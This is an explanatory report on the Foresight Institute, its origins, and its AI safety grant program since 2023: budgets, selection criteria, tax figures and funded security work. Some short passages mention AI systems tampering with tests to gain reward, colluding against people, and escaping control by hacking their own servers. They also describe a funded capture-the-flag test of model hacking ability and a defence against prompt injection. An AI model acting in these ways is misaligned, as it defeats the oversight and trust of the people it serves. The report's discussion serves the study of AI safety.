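# The Foresight Institute's grants and its Existential Hope program since 2023

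## What is the Foresight Institute, and why did it begin funding AI safety?

The Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that supports research on emerging technologies. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, which they understood as building things by placing individual atoms and molecules. According to Foresight Institute's *About*, its grants, events, prizes and fellowships now also cover AI, brain science, longevity and space. In August 2023 it opened a grant program for AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Its founding ideas help explain much of what it has funded since then.

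### *Engines of Creation*

Those ideas come from *Engines Of Creation*, which Drexler published in the year Foresight was founded. The book distinguished two styles of technology. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups; even a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of them. Molecular technology, which Drexler also called nanotechnology, would handle individual atoms and molecules with precision. Because the arrangement of atoms distinguishes coal from diamond and a tumour from healthy tissue, he expected a technology that controlled it to have large effects across medicine, materials, computing and manufacturing.

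Drexler took living cells as proof that programmable machines of molecular size can build complex molecules. A ribosome, the part of the cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and assembles a matching protein. He thought engineers would learn to design new proteins, use these as motors and bearings in tiny robot arms, and then use the arms to position molecules directly. The obstacle in 1986 was that nobody could predict how a long protein chain would fold into its working shape. Drexler argued that this was more a problem for scientists than for engineers, because evolution doesn't favor proteins whose folding is easy to predict, but a designer can choose ones that fold predictably.

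Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the book's foreword, imagined that nanotechnology would one day let people assemble trillions of molecular processors into intelligent machines. In a 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, the institute instead describes AI as guiding nanotechnology. It says the book paired nanotechnology, "the engine of creation", with AI, "the engine of design", which would work out what the molecular machinery should build.

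*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of devices that copy themselves, quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. It traces the institute's later guidelines for safe nanotechnology to fears of this kind. Drexler's remedy was foresight, which gave the institute its name. According to *Engines of Creation*, a review by Foresight International, a separate Australian organisation, he reasoned that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and that a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely. Since nobody can slow the pace, he argued, society has to get better at looking ahead and steering. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can slow the pace, which is a claim about politics. A reader who thinks governments can hold back a dangerous technology will see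 less need to race ahead with the protective ones. The institute has stayed on Drexler's side, and its appeal to donors from around 2018, *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, includes the heading "Selectively Advancing Beneficial Technologies".

Drexler's forecast has a mixed record. Protein design did become an engineering discipline, much as he argued it would, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The robot arms and molecular factories have not been built. In 2003 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Chemical & Engineering News* that assemblers of Drexler's kind were physically impossible. Drexler defended them, but American public money for nanotechnology went largely to materials science and very small devices. The Foresight Institute concedes that the engine of creation "has been lagging behind". It blames research funding, saying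 the subject is too interdisciplinary for universities and too early for venture capital. If Smalley was right that the chemistry does not allow such assemblers, more funding would not fix the problem.

The institute has therefore already spent decades waiting for one technology that it expected to transform the world, so its later statements about how soon AI will do so call for some caution. But by 2023 millions of people were using AI systems that could write essays and computer code, whereas nobody had ever built an assembler.

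### Prizes, fellowships and workshops

Before 2023, the institute mostly gave researchers recognition and opportunities to meet one another, and comparatively little money. Its best-known program is the Feynman Prize, which it has awarded for work in nanotechnology since 1993, with separate prizes for theory and experiment in most years. It also offers a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize to whoever first builds both a working robotic arm and a simple calculating circuit at the nanometre scale.

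Foresight Institute advertises "a track record of supporting Nobel Laureates decades before their acclaim". Two cases stand behind this. Foresight Institute's *Ben wins the Feynman Prize* (2025) names Fraser Stoddart, who won the prize in 2007 and a Nobel in 2016, and Baker, who won it twenty years before his. Only Baker's case fits the word "decades", and two names are a modest share of the sixty or so prizes that the institute has given. Nor does a prize for finished work show that the institute helped to bring the work about. Still, both men were working on molecules that do mechanical or designed tasks, the subject of Drexler's book, and the institute's judges noticed them early. (Ben Feringa, one of the two winners in 2025, already had a Nobel.)

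The fellowship dates from 2017. Impala's nonprofit database entry, *The Foresight Institute*, describes it as support for ten selected innovators in fields such as nanotechnology, longevity, AI and neurotechnology (tools that read, alter or model the nervous system). Fellows get a year of mentoring and contacts while they keep their jobs. The institute also ran two technical workshops a year. It told donors that scientists from different fields formed teams at these workshops and had two days to compete with project proposals. Between workshops, it ran standing groups, each with its own seminars. CoinDesk's *Allison Duettmann*, a 2023 conference biography, lists five: Intelligent Cooperation, Molecular Machines, Biotech & Health Extension, Neurotech, and Space. Intelligent Cooperation covered computer science, with an emphasis on cryptography and on how people and programs can deal with one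 another without a central authority. Security was already a theme of the institute's work, and in 2023 it launched the Norm Hardy Prize for computer security that ordinary users can manage.

AI safety was also on the Foresight Institute's agenda years before it offered grants for it. In its donor appeal, the institute invited sponsors to a closed strategy meeting on AGI in 2019 and asked for $30,000 to hold international workshops. The aim was to build a circle of experts who trusted one another enough to coordinate quickly in an emergency.

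### The people who run it

Allison Duettmann shaped the AI work more than anyone. She joined in 2015 and was president and chief executive until October 2026, according to Foresight Institute's page *Allison Duettmann*. She now sits on the board. She studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, with a focus on the philosophy of AI. SXSW's 2018 speaker biography, *Allison Duettmann*, said her research focused on reducing existential risks, especially those from AI. It also mentioned an index she kept of readings and people that inspire optimism about the long-term future, which later became the website Existential Hope. Foresight Institute names her as a co-initiator of the AI safety grants and a co-author of *Gaming the Future*, a book on cooperation in a world of many powerful parties.

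Peterson, who co-founded the institute, has returned as interim president. According to Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson*, she has a chemistry degree from MIT and has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. Outside the field, she is known for proposing the term "open source software" in 1998 for programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. The institute still appeals to that history. In its 2026 call for work on locally owned computers, it acknowledges that open software and open access to computing "can be dangerous in some ways", but argues that centralisation also carries risks. The institute says Drexler is no longer associated with it, although he too moved towards AI. EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes his more recent research as an approach to AI risk called Comprehensive AI Services,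 in which advanced AI takes the form of many specialised services.

Beatrice Erkers directs the Existential Hope program, which promotes detailed pictures of good futures. Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* describes her as the program's co-founder and a host of its podcast. Existential Hope describes itself as an initiative of the institute that brings the institute's work to the public. Karolina Eklöw, the chief operating officer, has run the institute's operations since she joined in 2025.

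### Terms

AI safety covers harm that AI systems cause through their own behaviour and harm that people cause by misusing or stealing them. For example, a researcher might check whether a model that was rewarded in training for passing software tests has learned to tamper with the tests.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. A system that could write a firm's software, draft its contracts and plan its experiments as well as the employees who do those jobs would arguably qualify, while a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people who predict different dates for it may have different systems in mind.

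An existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys humanity or most of the value its future could have had. Drexler's runaway replicators are one example. Another is a worldwide tyranny that leaves people alive but that nobody can ever overthrow. Foresight judges applications partly by how much a project can reduce existential risks from AI.

A multipolar world is a future in which many people, institutions and AI systems hold power and none dominates. For example, five companies in three countries might each run AI systems of similar strength, so that the others could check any one of them. The world would stop being multipolar if one company pulled so far ahead that nobody could resist it. People around Foresight have long preferred a multipolar world. Duettmann co-wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks: Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks*, a paper listed in the Lifeboat Foundation's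 *Allison Duettmann, M.S*. But having more holders of power creates more chances that one of them does something catastrophic, and the AI systems might also collude against the people they serve.

The term d/acc comes from *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published in November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, though Buterin also let it stand for decentralisation and democracy. He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. Better air filtration, for example, makes every epidemic less dangerous, including deliberate ones, and is hard to turn into a weapon. The essay appeared three months after Foresight announced its AI safety grants, so it cannot have inspired them, but it named an approach the institute already shared.

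Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Its members might compare charities by how many deaths each prevents per thousand dollars, and give to one that distributes mosquito nets because it prevents the most. Many extend this reasoning to future generations and conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves a large share of the money. As a result, EA donors were some of the earliest and largest funders of AI safety. The EA and Foresight communities overlap, and Duettmann has presented Foresight's work at EA conferences.

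### The decision of August 2023

The Foresight Institute had been interested in AI for decades before it received funding for AI safety grants in 2023. In a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, it announced that it could now grant $1 million to $1.2 million a year for work on brain science, computer security and cooperation among many AI systems. It chose these areas because it considered them "potentially under-explored", and it wanted projects to make a significant difference to AI safety "within short timelines", the field's shorthand for the view that AGI may be only years away. It did not argue in the post that the areas were under-explored or that timelines were short.

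The case for funding under-explored areas rests on diminishing returns. A million dollars a year would make little difference in a subject where large companies and foundations already pay hundreds of researchers. In an almost empty field, it can pay for the first few serious attempts, whose results help later funders decide whether to follow. But a field may be empty because informed people looked at it and found it unpromising, a possibility that the word "potentially" rightly leaves open. The institute was well placed to judge in one respect, since its Neurotech and Intelligent Cooperation groups had put it in touch with the people who might do the work. Outsiders also have reason to doubt its judgment, because an organisation that has spent years on particular subjects is likely to think that everyone else neglects them.

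If AGI arrives in five years, a safety project that needs twenty will be too late, so a funder who takes that possibility seriously should prefer work that can produce results soon. Foresight follows this reasoning in its 2026 call, giving priority to projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years.

The two reasons do not always favour the same projects. The clearest example is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that the model behaves as the brain does. Few AI safety funders support it, partly because it looks slow, which is a serious drawback if AGI is near. In its 2023 announcement, the Foresight Institute asked for "lo-fi" approaches alongside full emulation. These predict an organism's behaviour from recordings of its actions and neural activity, without copying every connection, and the institute describes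 them as faster and cheaper.

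## How has the grant program changed since 2023, and how much has it paid out?

The grant program began with about $1 million a year for three areas of research. The Foresight Institute announced roughly $5 million a year in 2025 and about $3 million in 2026, and it has changed the research areas several times. It paid $856,909 in grants of all kinds in 2023 and $1,468,345 in 2024, roughly in line with what it had announced. Its most recent public accounts cover 2024, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it has paid out the larger budgets.

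### The calls for proposals

| Call | Areas | Announced budget per year | Size of grants | Deadlines and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Brain science; computer security; cooperation among many AI systems | $1–1.2 million | Not stated | Any time |
| November 2024 | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting | $1.5–2 million | Not stated | Quarterly; 8 weeks |
| January 2025 | The same four | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Quarterly; 8–12 weeks |
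| May 2025 | The same four, divided into specific requests | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Quarterly; 8–12 weeks |
| First half of 2026 | Security; private AI; cooperative AI; tools for science and forecasting; brain science; longevity; nanotechnology | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 | Quarterly; about 2 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Local computing; coordination and accountability; AI-driven biology, brain science and nanotechnology | Not stated | $30,000–100,000 | 31 October; about 3 months |

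In 2023 the institute took applications at any time and aimed to decide fast so that researchers could start quickly. It received more than fifty applications in the first months, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). By that autumn it had approved two, for $52,682 and $70,000. It later reported that it had funded ten projects for a total of $440,000.

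In late 2024 the Foresight Institute added a fourth area, covering AI tools that speed up safety research and better ways of forecasting what AI will do. It also replaced rolling applications with quarterly deadlines. Early the next year, its *Request for Proposals* (2025) nearly tripled the budget. Contributions to the institute had risen from $2.9 million to $8 million the year before, according to its tax returns. The same call excluded "general AI alignment research", meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many other funders already pay for that, so the exclusion fits the aim of filling gaps.

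Until the spring of 2025, researchers could propose almost anything within the four areas. The Foresight Institute then published requests for specific work in 39 areas. It still accepted general proposals, but warned in its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) that it would hold them to "a far higher standard" and advised against sending them. Specific requests let a funder direct money to problems that nobody has volunteered to work on. But the funder has to know which problems those are, and applicants with ideas it has not thought of start at a disadvantage. The institute chose these fields because few people had explored them, so these drawbacks are larger than usual.

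In its November 2025 newsletter, the Foresight Institute said it would start favouring projects that use AI as their main means of making progress, and applicants who wanted to work at its planned workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin. It would accept applicants who wanted funding without a workspace only "in exceptional cases". It also announced monthly deadlines for 2026, but had returned to quarterly ones by June.

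By June 2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* put the yearly budget at about $3 million. The cut to AI safety was probably deeper than the drop in the headline figures, because the $3 million also covered longevity and nanotechnology, for which the institute had run separate "fast grants" of around $10,000 in 2025. The usual maximum grant also fell, from more than $300,000 to $100,000. The budget would cover thirty grants of $100,000, each enough to support one researcher or a very small team for about a year.

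The institute did not say why the budget shrank. One possible cause is the workspaces, whose money may have come from the same donors. Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) put its rent for all of 2024 at $2,174, so the offices and the computers in them were largely new costs. Or the institute may have announced $5 million expecting donations that did not arrive. The accounts for 2025 should help show which explanation is right.

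The autumn 2026 call, a new version of *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, reorganised the program into three "layers". The first funds computing hardware that people own and control themselves. Another, on coordination and accountability, covers ways for people and AI systems to work together, and independent institutions that assess or insure against AI risk. The remaining layer funds the use of AI in biology, brain science and nanotechnology. The call no longer has separate headings for computer security, one of the three original areas, or forecasting, which the institute had added less than two years before.

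Grants in this round typically run from $30,000 to $100,000 but can be larger. The institute plans to give smaller amounts to human empowerment and to AI insurance and open governance, two of the topics in the coordination layer. It does not state a yearly total. The deadline is 31 October 2026 and review takes about three months, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027. In late 2024 the institute promised decisions in eight weeks. The longer wait is odd for a program that asks applicants to assume little time remains before AGI, although three months is still short by the standards of public research funding.

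The Foresight Institute also revised the call while it was open. In the 7 September version, it named centralisation as the danger in today's AI ecosystem and considered applications for funding alone only in exceptional cases. By October, it had added "civilization-destroying capabilities" as a second danger and dropped the sentence about exceptional cases. It still gives priority to people who will spend time at a workspace, but researchers who cannot move to San Francisco or Berlin now have a somewhat better reason to apply.

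### How the institute chooses

Under the January 2025 procedure, an applicant filled in a form with project details and requested references. An initial "peer review" then checked whether the project fell within the four areas and met the basic requirements. If it did, the institute sent the proposal to at least three technical advisors and interviewed the applicant for fifteen minutes while the advisors were reading it. Staff dealt with remaining technical questions by email.

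The institute simplified this procedure within months. Under its May 2025 terms, staff did the first review, the interview became optional, and the institute no longer promised a minimum number of advisors. The 2026 procedure is much the same. Staff read every proposal, send the strong ones to technical advisors, and may follow up with written questions or a short call.

The change in how the institute describes its first review matters more than the missing interview. At the start of 2025 this review was a check on scope and eligibility. In 2026 staff judge proposals "for fit and quality", so they can reject a proposal as weak before any specialist has read it. The institute reported six employees on its 2024 tax return, and its funding areas now range from cooperation among AI systems to gene therapy. This screening saves the advisors a lot of reading, but generalists find it hardest to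 judge unusual proposals in unfamiliar subjects, which are the kind the program exists to find. The institute doesn't give rejected applicants individual feedback because it says it gets too many applications.

People can also get funding more quickly through project competitions at the institute's workshops. Three winners at a 2025 workshop on AI and longevity received a $10,000 grant to pursue their project, and the institute told applicants to its neurotechnology workshop that projects from the event would be eligible for grants.

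Applicants in autumn 2026 can also let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which may evaluate them and consider adding its own money. This gives applicants a second chance at funding from a single form. Foresight doesn't explain in the call what Lightcone Commons is or who makes its decisions.

### The criteria

The institute has judged applications by the same five criteria since January 2025. It asks how much a project could reduce existential risks from AI, whether the project can make meaningful progress before AGI arrives (so the institute prefers milestones within one to three years), whether it fits the areas of the call, whether the applicants can carry it out, and whether a risky idea would bring a large benefit if it worked.

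Some of these criteria can conflict. The institute encourages "speculative, high-risk projects", but it also gives priority to teams with proven expertise and to work with results due soon. A newcomer with a strange idea that needs five years would do well only on the first criterion, while an established laboratory with a safe two-year plan would do well only on the other two. The institute publishes no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell which it would rather fund. Together, the criteria best suit small experiments by experienced researchers, who can test a risky idea within a year and drop it if it fails. The 2026 grant sizes also suit that kind of project.

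The autumn call leaves unclear how AI risk applies to the scientific areas. In the June 2026 version, the institute exempted longevity and nanotechnology from the safety criteria. The autumn call covers both areas but lists no such exemption. Read literally, this means the institute will judge a project on storing human tissue by how far it reduces existential risks from AI. The institute may have left out the exemption by mistake. If it removed the exemption deliberately, applicants in biology need a much more elaborate argument than they did in June.

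The 2026 calls added a preference for AI-driven work and a position on publishing results. By June 2026 the institute preferred open-source projects "unless there are specific reasons preventing it", and in the autumn call it requires grantees to release their code, data and other outputs. There is a strong case for this when a donor pays for research as a public good, because others can check the results and build on them without asking permission, but it is weaker for results that could help an attacker, such as a tool that finds flaws in other people's software. Under the June wording a researcher could have withheld such a tool, while the autumn wording does not mention exceptions. Security no longer has its own heading, so the problem may come up less often than it would have a year earlier, but some work in biology raises it too.

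### The terms

Individuals, teams, nonprofits and companies may apply, but companies must explain why they need a grant. The institute usually pays the full amount at once. For larger projects that last several years, it may pay in stages, making each payment only after the grantee has reached the previous milestones.

The institute limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs, such as salaries and computing. Overhead is what a host organisation charges for shared costs, such as buildings and accountants. American universities often charge the federal government 50% or more, so they usually have to forgo most of their normal charge to accept a Foresight grant. The cap leaves more of a small budget for research. It also favours independent researchers and small nonprofits, which have fewer shared costs.

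Before it pays, the institute asks for an itemised budget, a project plan and documents about the applicant's organisation. It also asks about criminal proceedings, bankruptcy and any connection to Foresight. In 2025 grantees had to report twice a year and compare their progress with agreed milestones. In its 2026 terms, the institute asks for "brief progress updates at regular intervals" on the same matters.

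### Where the money comes from

In June 2026 the institute credited the program to private funders and to three named organisations: Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology; Gigafund, a venture capital firm; and 100 Plus Capital. It does not say how much each gave. Foresight Institute lists Sonia Arrison, one of its board members, with 100 Plus Capital, so at least one of the three has a representative among the people who oversee the institute. That is common among small charities, whose directors often give or raise money themselves. (Existential Hope has other support: Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a grant of $485,000 to expand it.)

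The early program relied on a recurring donation of about $1 million a year, which was soon too little to fund all the applicants the Foresight Institute wanted to support. In an appeal on Manifund, a public fundraising website for charitable projects, the institute reported that it had turned away twelve applications it considered worthy, which together had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million. It had often given successful applicants only the lowest amount they could use. It estimated that the ten projects that shared $440,000 could have made good use of $2.4 million.

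These figures give some support to the institute's claim that a lack of money was limiting the program. However, the institute wrote them for an appeal, it alone judged which applications were worthy, and applicants have reason to ask for more than the minimum. The institute divided $440,000 among ten of the 22 projects it liked, although it estimated that those ten could have used about $240,000 each on average. The same money would have fully funded only about two of them, so the institute seems to have preferred many small trials to a few well-supported ones.

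The appeal set a goal of $1 million but would have accepted as little as $5,000 or as much as $3 million. The institute planned to pass on 80% of the money in grants and spend the other 20% ($200,000 of a $1 million donation) on running the program, including advisors, checks on grantees, transfer fees and evaluations of the grants' effects. Spending 20% on administration is high for an organisation that only distributes money, but small grants are expensive to administer for their size, since a $50,000 grant needs nearly as much checking as one of $500,000.

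In 2024 the institute received a far larger sum, about $4.5 million in cryptocurrency, which the donor had reserved for AI safety and for an endowment. The tax return records nearly all of it as a single contribution, which made up 56% of donations to the institute that year. The return does not disclose the donor's name, and US law does not require public charities to do so.

The gift made the institute richer but also more dependent on very few people. To measure how broad a charity's support is, the IRS discounts most of what the largest donors give. The public's share of Foresight's support, measured this way, fell from 76% to 53% in one year. A charity needs only a third to keep its public charity status, so Foresight's was not at risk. But a program like this can shrink quickly if one or two donors lose interest.

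Cryptocurrency adds another uncertainty. The Foresight Institute's general rule is to convert gifts of cryptocurrency into dollars as soon as it reasonably can, and its board must approve any decision to hold them longer. At the end of 2024 it still held cryptocurrency, mostly bitcoin, recorded at its cost of $3 million, about a third of the institute's $8.9 million in total assets. The market value may have been quite different. Changes in cryptocurrency prices, which are unrelated to AI safety, may noticeably affect how many grants the institute can afford from one year to the next.

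### What it has paid

American charities report their grants each year on Form 990, a public tax form. The totals in the table below cover all the institute's grants, whereas the budgets cover only the AI program.

| Year | Announced AI budget | All grants paid | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1–1.2 million a year, from August | $856,909 | $2,623,084 |
| 2024 | $1–1.2 million; $1.5–2 million from November | $1,468,345 | $3,749,519 |
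| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | No public figure | No public figure |
| 2026 | About $3 million, as of June | Year not over | Year not over |

The 2023 total is of limited use for judging the AI program, which existed for only the last five months of that year. In 2024, the AI safety program cost $1,521,588, according to the audited accounts. This is about $53,000 more than all the grants on the 2024 tax form, so some of it must have gone on other things, perhaps advisors or administration. Because the two figures are so close, AI safety probably accounted for most of the institute's grantmaking. The institute also appears to have spent at least as much as it had promised in 2023, and roughly the lower end of what it announced in November 2024.

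The institute planned to give out $5 million in grants in 2025. In its newsletter in mid-2025, it wrote "We give out $5M in grants each year", but it had not given out that much in any earlier year. The sum would have exceeded everything it spent in 2024, including salaries and events. At the end of 2024, it held $1.4 million that donors had reserved for AI safety and another $2 million for an endowment for whole-brain emulation. To give out even $4.5 million, it needed about $3 million beyond the AI safety money, from new donations or its other reserves. It may well have found the money, since contributions had grown every year since 2020.

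The institute signed its 2024 return on 13 November 2025. If it keeps to the same schedule, its 2025 return will appear in mid-November 2026, after the deadline for the autumn call.

The 2024 tax return gives a partial picture of individual grants. About $779,000 went to organisations in the United States, $596,000 to recipients abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States. Nine of the American organisations received research grants, with a median of $77,116. The largest was $145,419, to Empiriqal. FAR AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, received $107,110 and the University of Pennsylvania $100,000. Two of the nine were limited liability companies, so the institute does seem to be open to funding businesses. The return also lists $20,000 to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, both described only as "general purpose".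 Neither payment has an obvious connection with AI safety, which is a reason not to treat the total on the tax form as the program's total.

The nine research grants account for about half of the money the institute gave away in 2024. The published data omit the foreign recipients' names and the number of individual recipients, so it is impossible to calculate a median for all grants. In January 2025 the institute mentioned a grant of "over $300,000", but no American organisation received that much in 2024. The money may have gone abroad, or the institute may have paid it in 2023 or in instalments.

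The June and October 2026 versions of the institute's grants page together list at least 63 grantees, including people and organisations, but not the amounts they received. Some of them worked on longevity or nanotechnology. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it can supply a missing amount only if someone else has published it. Donors will often have to ask the institute how much it paid for a particular piece of work.

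### Grants to people the institute already knows

Some grantees also belong to the network the institute built through its fellowships and events. For example, the chemist Dean Thomas appears in the newsletter as a Foresight fellow and on the website as a grantee. The neuroscientists Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording spoke at its events in 2023 and are also on the list of grantees. A funder that has known a researcher for years can judge their character and ability better than it could from an application form, but it may also overlook equally good people it has never met.

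In its terms for 2025 and 2026, the institute neither bars fellows from applying nor says that they have an advantage. It asks applicants to declare their connections to Foresight but has not published how it uses this information, such as whether a staff member or advisor who knows the applicant must step aside. Its tax return describes a policy requiring officers and directors to disclose a financial interest in a transaction to those considering it. That policy doesn't cover a mentor who reviews a former fellow's proposal but has no financial interest in it.

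One past grantee also has a connection to the board. The institute lists Mark Miller of Agoric, a software company, among its past grantees, and it lists Dean Tribble, a board member, with the same company. For 2024 the institute reported no grants to related persons, a category that on the American form includes directors, major donors, members of the selection committee and their families. The grant may have been made in another year, or it may fall outside the form's definition. Miller is a well-known computer security researcher whom many panels would have been glad to fund, and there is no sign that anyone acted improperly. But cases like this are hard to avoid in a small field, and the institute could easily publish a rule on who decides them.

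### Evaluation

In its Manifund appeal, the institute identified the two most likely ways the program could fail. Most projects might do worse than expected or miss their milestones, or the chosen areas might prove to have little to do with making AI safe, so that even successful projects would achieve little. The institute also asked donors to cover the cost of evaluating the impact of the program and of specific grants.

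In June 2026 the "Transparency & Impact" section of the institute's website contained the 2024 tax return, the auditor's report and a feedback form, but no evaluation of the whole grant portfolio. An auditor checks whether the accounts are accurate, not whether the research was good. The institute's newsletters do report results from individual grants, including a review of security problems among interacting AI systems and a survey of progress in brain emulation. However, the institute chose which results to mention, and readers learn nothing from them about the projects that failed.

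The institute could test for the first kind of failure by publishing the share of agreed milestones that grantees reached. Grantees already report this information, and the institute would not need to name anyone. A program that deliberately funds risky projects should expect many failures, so a share close to 100% would suggest that it had been too cautious. The institute could also follow up the twelve applications that it liked but could not afford. If most of those projects went ahead with other funding, the areas were less neglected than the institute believed, but if most never happened, its grants probably made a difference to the ten that it chose.

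The second kind of failure is harder to detect because nobody can yet observe whether a project has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. An evaluator would have to look for intermediate signs, such as an AI company adopting a security tool or a larger funder continuing the work. The institute invited some of this scrutiny in its appeal by offering to fund studies of "why this area may not be impactful", an unusual offer for a funder to make about its own priorities.

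## What has it funded in computer security, private AI and local computing?

The Foresight Institute has funded tests of how well AI systems can hack, training for people who defend them, research on cryptography, and tools that let outsiders inspect an AI system without seeing its owner's secrets. In autumn 2026 it began asking for small computing clusters that people can own and run at home. In its calls, the institute describes the purpose of the security grants but not their results, so it is easier to judge whether they were sensible choices than whether they achieved much.

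### Why security counts as AI safety

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other computers and try to remove the restrictions its developer put on it. Weak security could also let a model that pursues aims of its own break into the servers that run it. So even a company that trains its models carefully depends on ordinary computer security to keep them under control.

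In 2025 the Foresight Institute also gave a broader reason for this funding, arguing that people who want AGI to go well can try to influence AI systems, humans, or the arrangements through which the two cooperate. Since many funders already worked on the first, it chose to strengthen the other two, and it counted computer security among the arrangements for cooperation. Its early grant program covered cryptography that helps rival AI developers coordinate, and ways to verify claims about a system without exposing private information. For example, two AI companies that agreed to limit the size of their next models would each want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its trade secrets.

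In its 2025 call for security projects, the Foresight Institute wrote that "reactive, piecemeal and human-driven" defence could not keep up with attacks that use AI. An attacker's AI can search many programs for flaws at once, but a defender has to find each flaw, write a repair and get everyone to install it. The institute wanted to fund AI that finds flaws before attackers do, software that comes with a proof that it is correct, and ways to protect data while a computer is processing it. It hoped to start with the most capable AI systems and with critical infrastructure such as power and nuclear plants.

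Events have supported the premise that AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. In a call for cybersecurity research, ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds ambitious science, cites a report by the company AISLE that it discovered 12 out of 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. ARIA also cites the AI company Anthropic's account of a spying campaign that AI orchestrated. But these cases don't show which side gains more. Defenders can examine their code before they release it, but attackers need only one flaw that somebody has been slow to repair. Finding flaws faster will do little for organizations that are slow to install updates, such as a power company that takes six months.

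Security also cannot make a model behave well, since a data centre that is secure against theft protects a deceptive model as effectively as an honest one. The field is less neglected than it was in 2023, since ARIA now funds it and Anthropic has its own project to secure critical software. This may be one reason Foresight no longer gives security its own heading.

### Tests, training and broken protections

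One early grant paid for a test of how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can carry out cyberattacks. The researchers proposed to use capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants try to find a piece of data hidden in a practice system. According to the Foresight Institute's project summary, they wanted to measure how useful the models would be to criminals and to learn about the risk that an advanced model might escape human control by hacking the servers it runs on. Scores from such a test go out of date with each new generation of models, but the exercises may stay useful for longer because other researchers can run them again.

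The institute also paid for courses where company staff practise defending language models, and for a database of AI security incidents. Such a database helps defenders distinguish attacks that happen in practice from those that have only worked in a laboratory, but it is limited because companies have little reason to report incidents that embarrass them.

Another project dealt with cryptographic protections for AI. Some are meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Others are watermarks, hidden signals that help show where a model came from. The researchers planned to write exact threat models, which are descriptions of what an attacker knows and can do. A claim that a protection is secure has no definite meaning without one, because a watermark might survive an attacker who can only send questions to a model but fail against one who has a copy of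 it. They expected to show that many existing protections fail. Foresight later described the project as identifying overlooked vulnerabilities, but did not say how many there were or which protections they affected.

This grant probably went to Florian Tramèr, but the institute lists recipients and projects separately, and the match assumes that both lists are in the same order. Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* describes his laboratory at ETH Zurich as studying the worst-case behaviour of language models under attack. The effect of such a small grant is hard to trace. Schmidt Sciences, a much larger philanthropic funder, also lists Tramèr as a grantee and reports that he helped to develop CaMeL, a defence that prevents instructions hidden in a document from taking over an AI agent. Foresight's funding of the same researcher is not enough to credit it with CaMeL.

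### Proving that software is correct

A program that passes every test may still have flaws that nobody tested for. Formal verification aims to rule them out. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the code meets it in every possible case. For example, the specification of a bank's software might say that no transfer between accounts ever creates or destroys money. A proof would cover every possible transfer, including those that no test had tried. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the engineers' reasoning.

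The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. It comes from Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group of Gernot Heiser, a past Foresight grantee. The group proved that seL4's code meets its specification, that it keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission, and that the version the machine runs is a faithful translation of the code. The group completed these proofs years before Foresight offered AI safety grants, so they may explain why the institute wanted to fund Heiser, but they are not results of its grant.

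SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how expert teams of hackers could not break verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. The software came from a program that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017.

The main drawback of verification is the labor it requires. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is very small for the core of an operating system. SOTA Letters estimates that verifying it took 27 person-years. *AI for Program Reasoning*, a research project's website, puts the figure at 20 and reports that the work required 200,000 lines of handwritten specifications. At the pace implied by the higher estimate, a $100,000 grant that supports one researcher for a year would pay for verifying about 340 lines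 of code, while the core of Linux has tens of millions.

This is why Foresight asks for AI tools that make verification cheaper, rather than only paying people to write proofs. The task suits AI unusually well because a proof assistant rejects wrong proofs, so engineers can use a language model without trusting it, even though it often makes convincing mistakes. Progress has been uneven. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but misapplied the technique needed to prove it. The researchers instead combined a model trained for the task with a program that repairs errors in the model's proposed steps. One theorem is weak evidence of what newer models can do, and the cost of verification may fall quickly.

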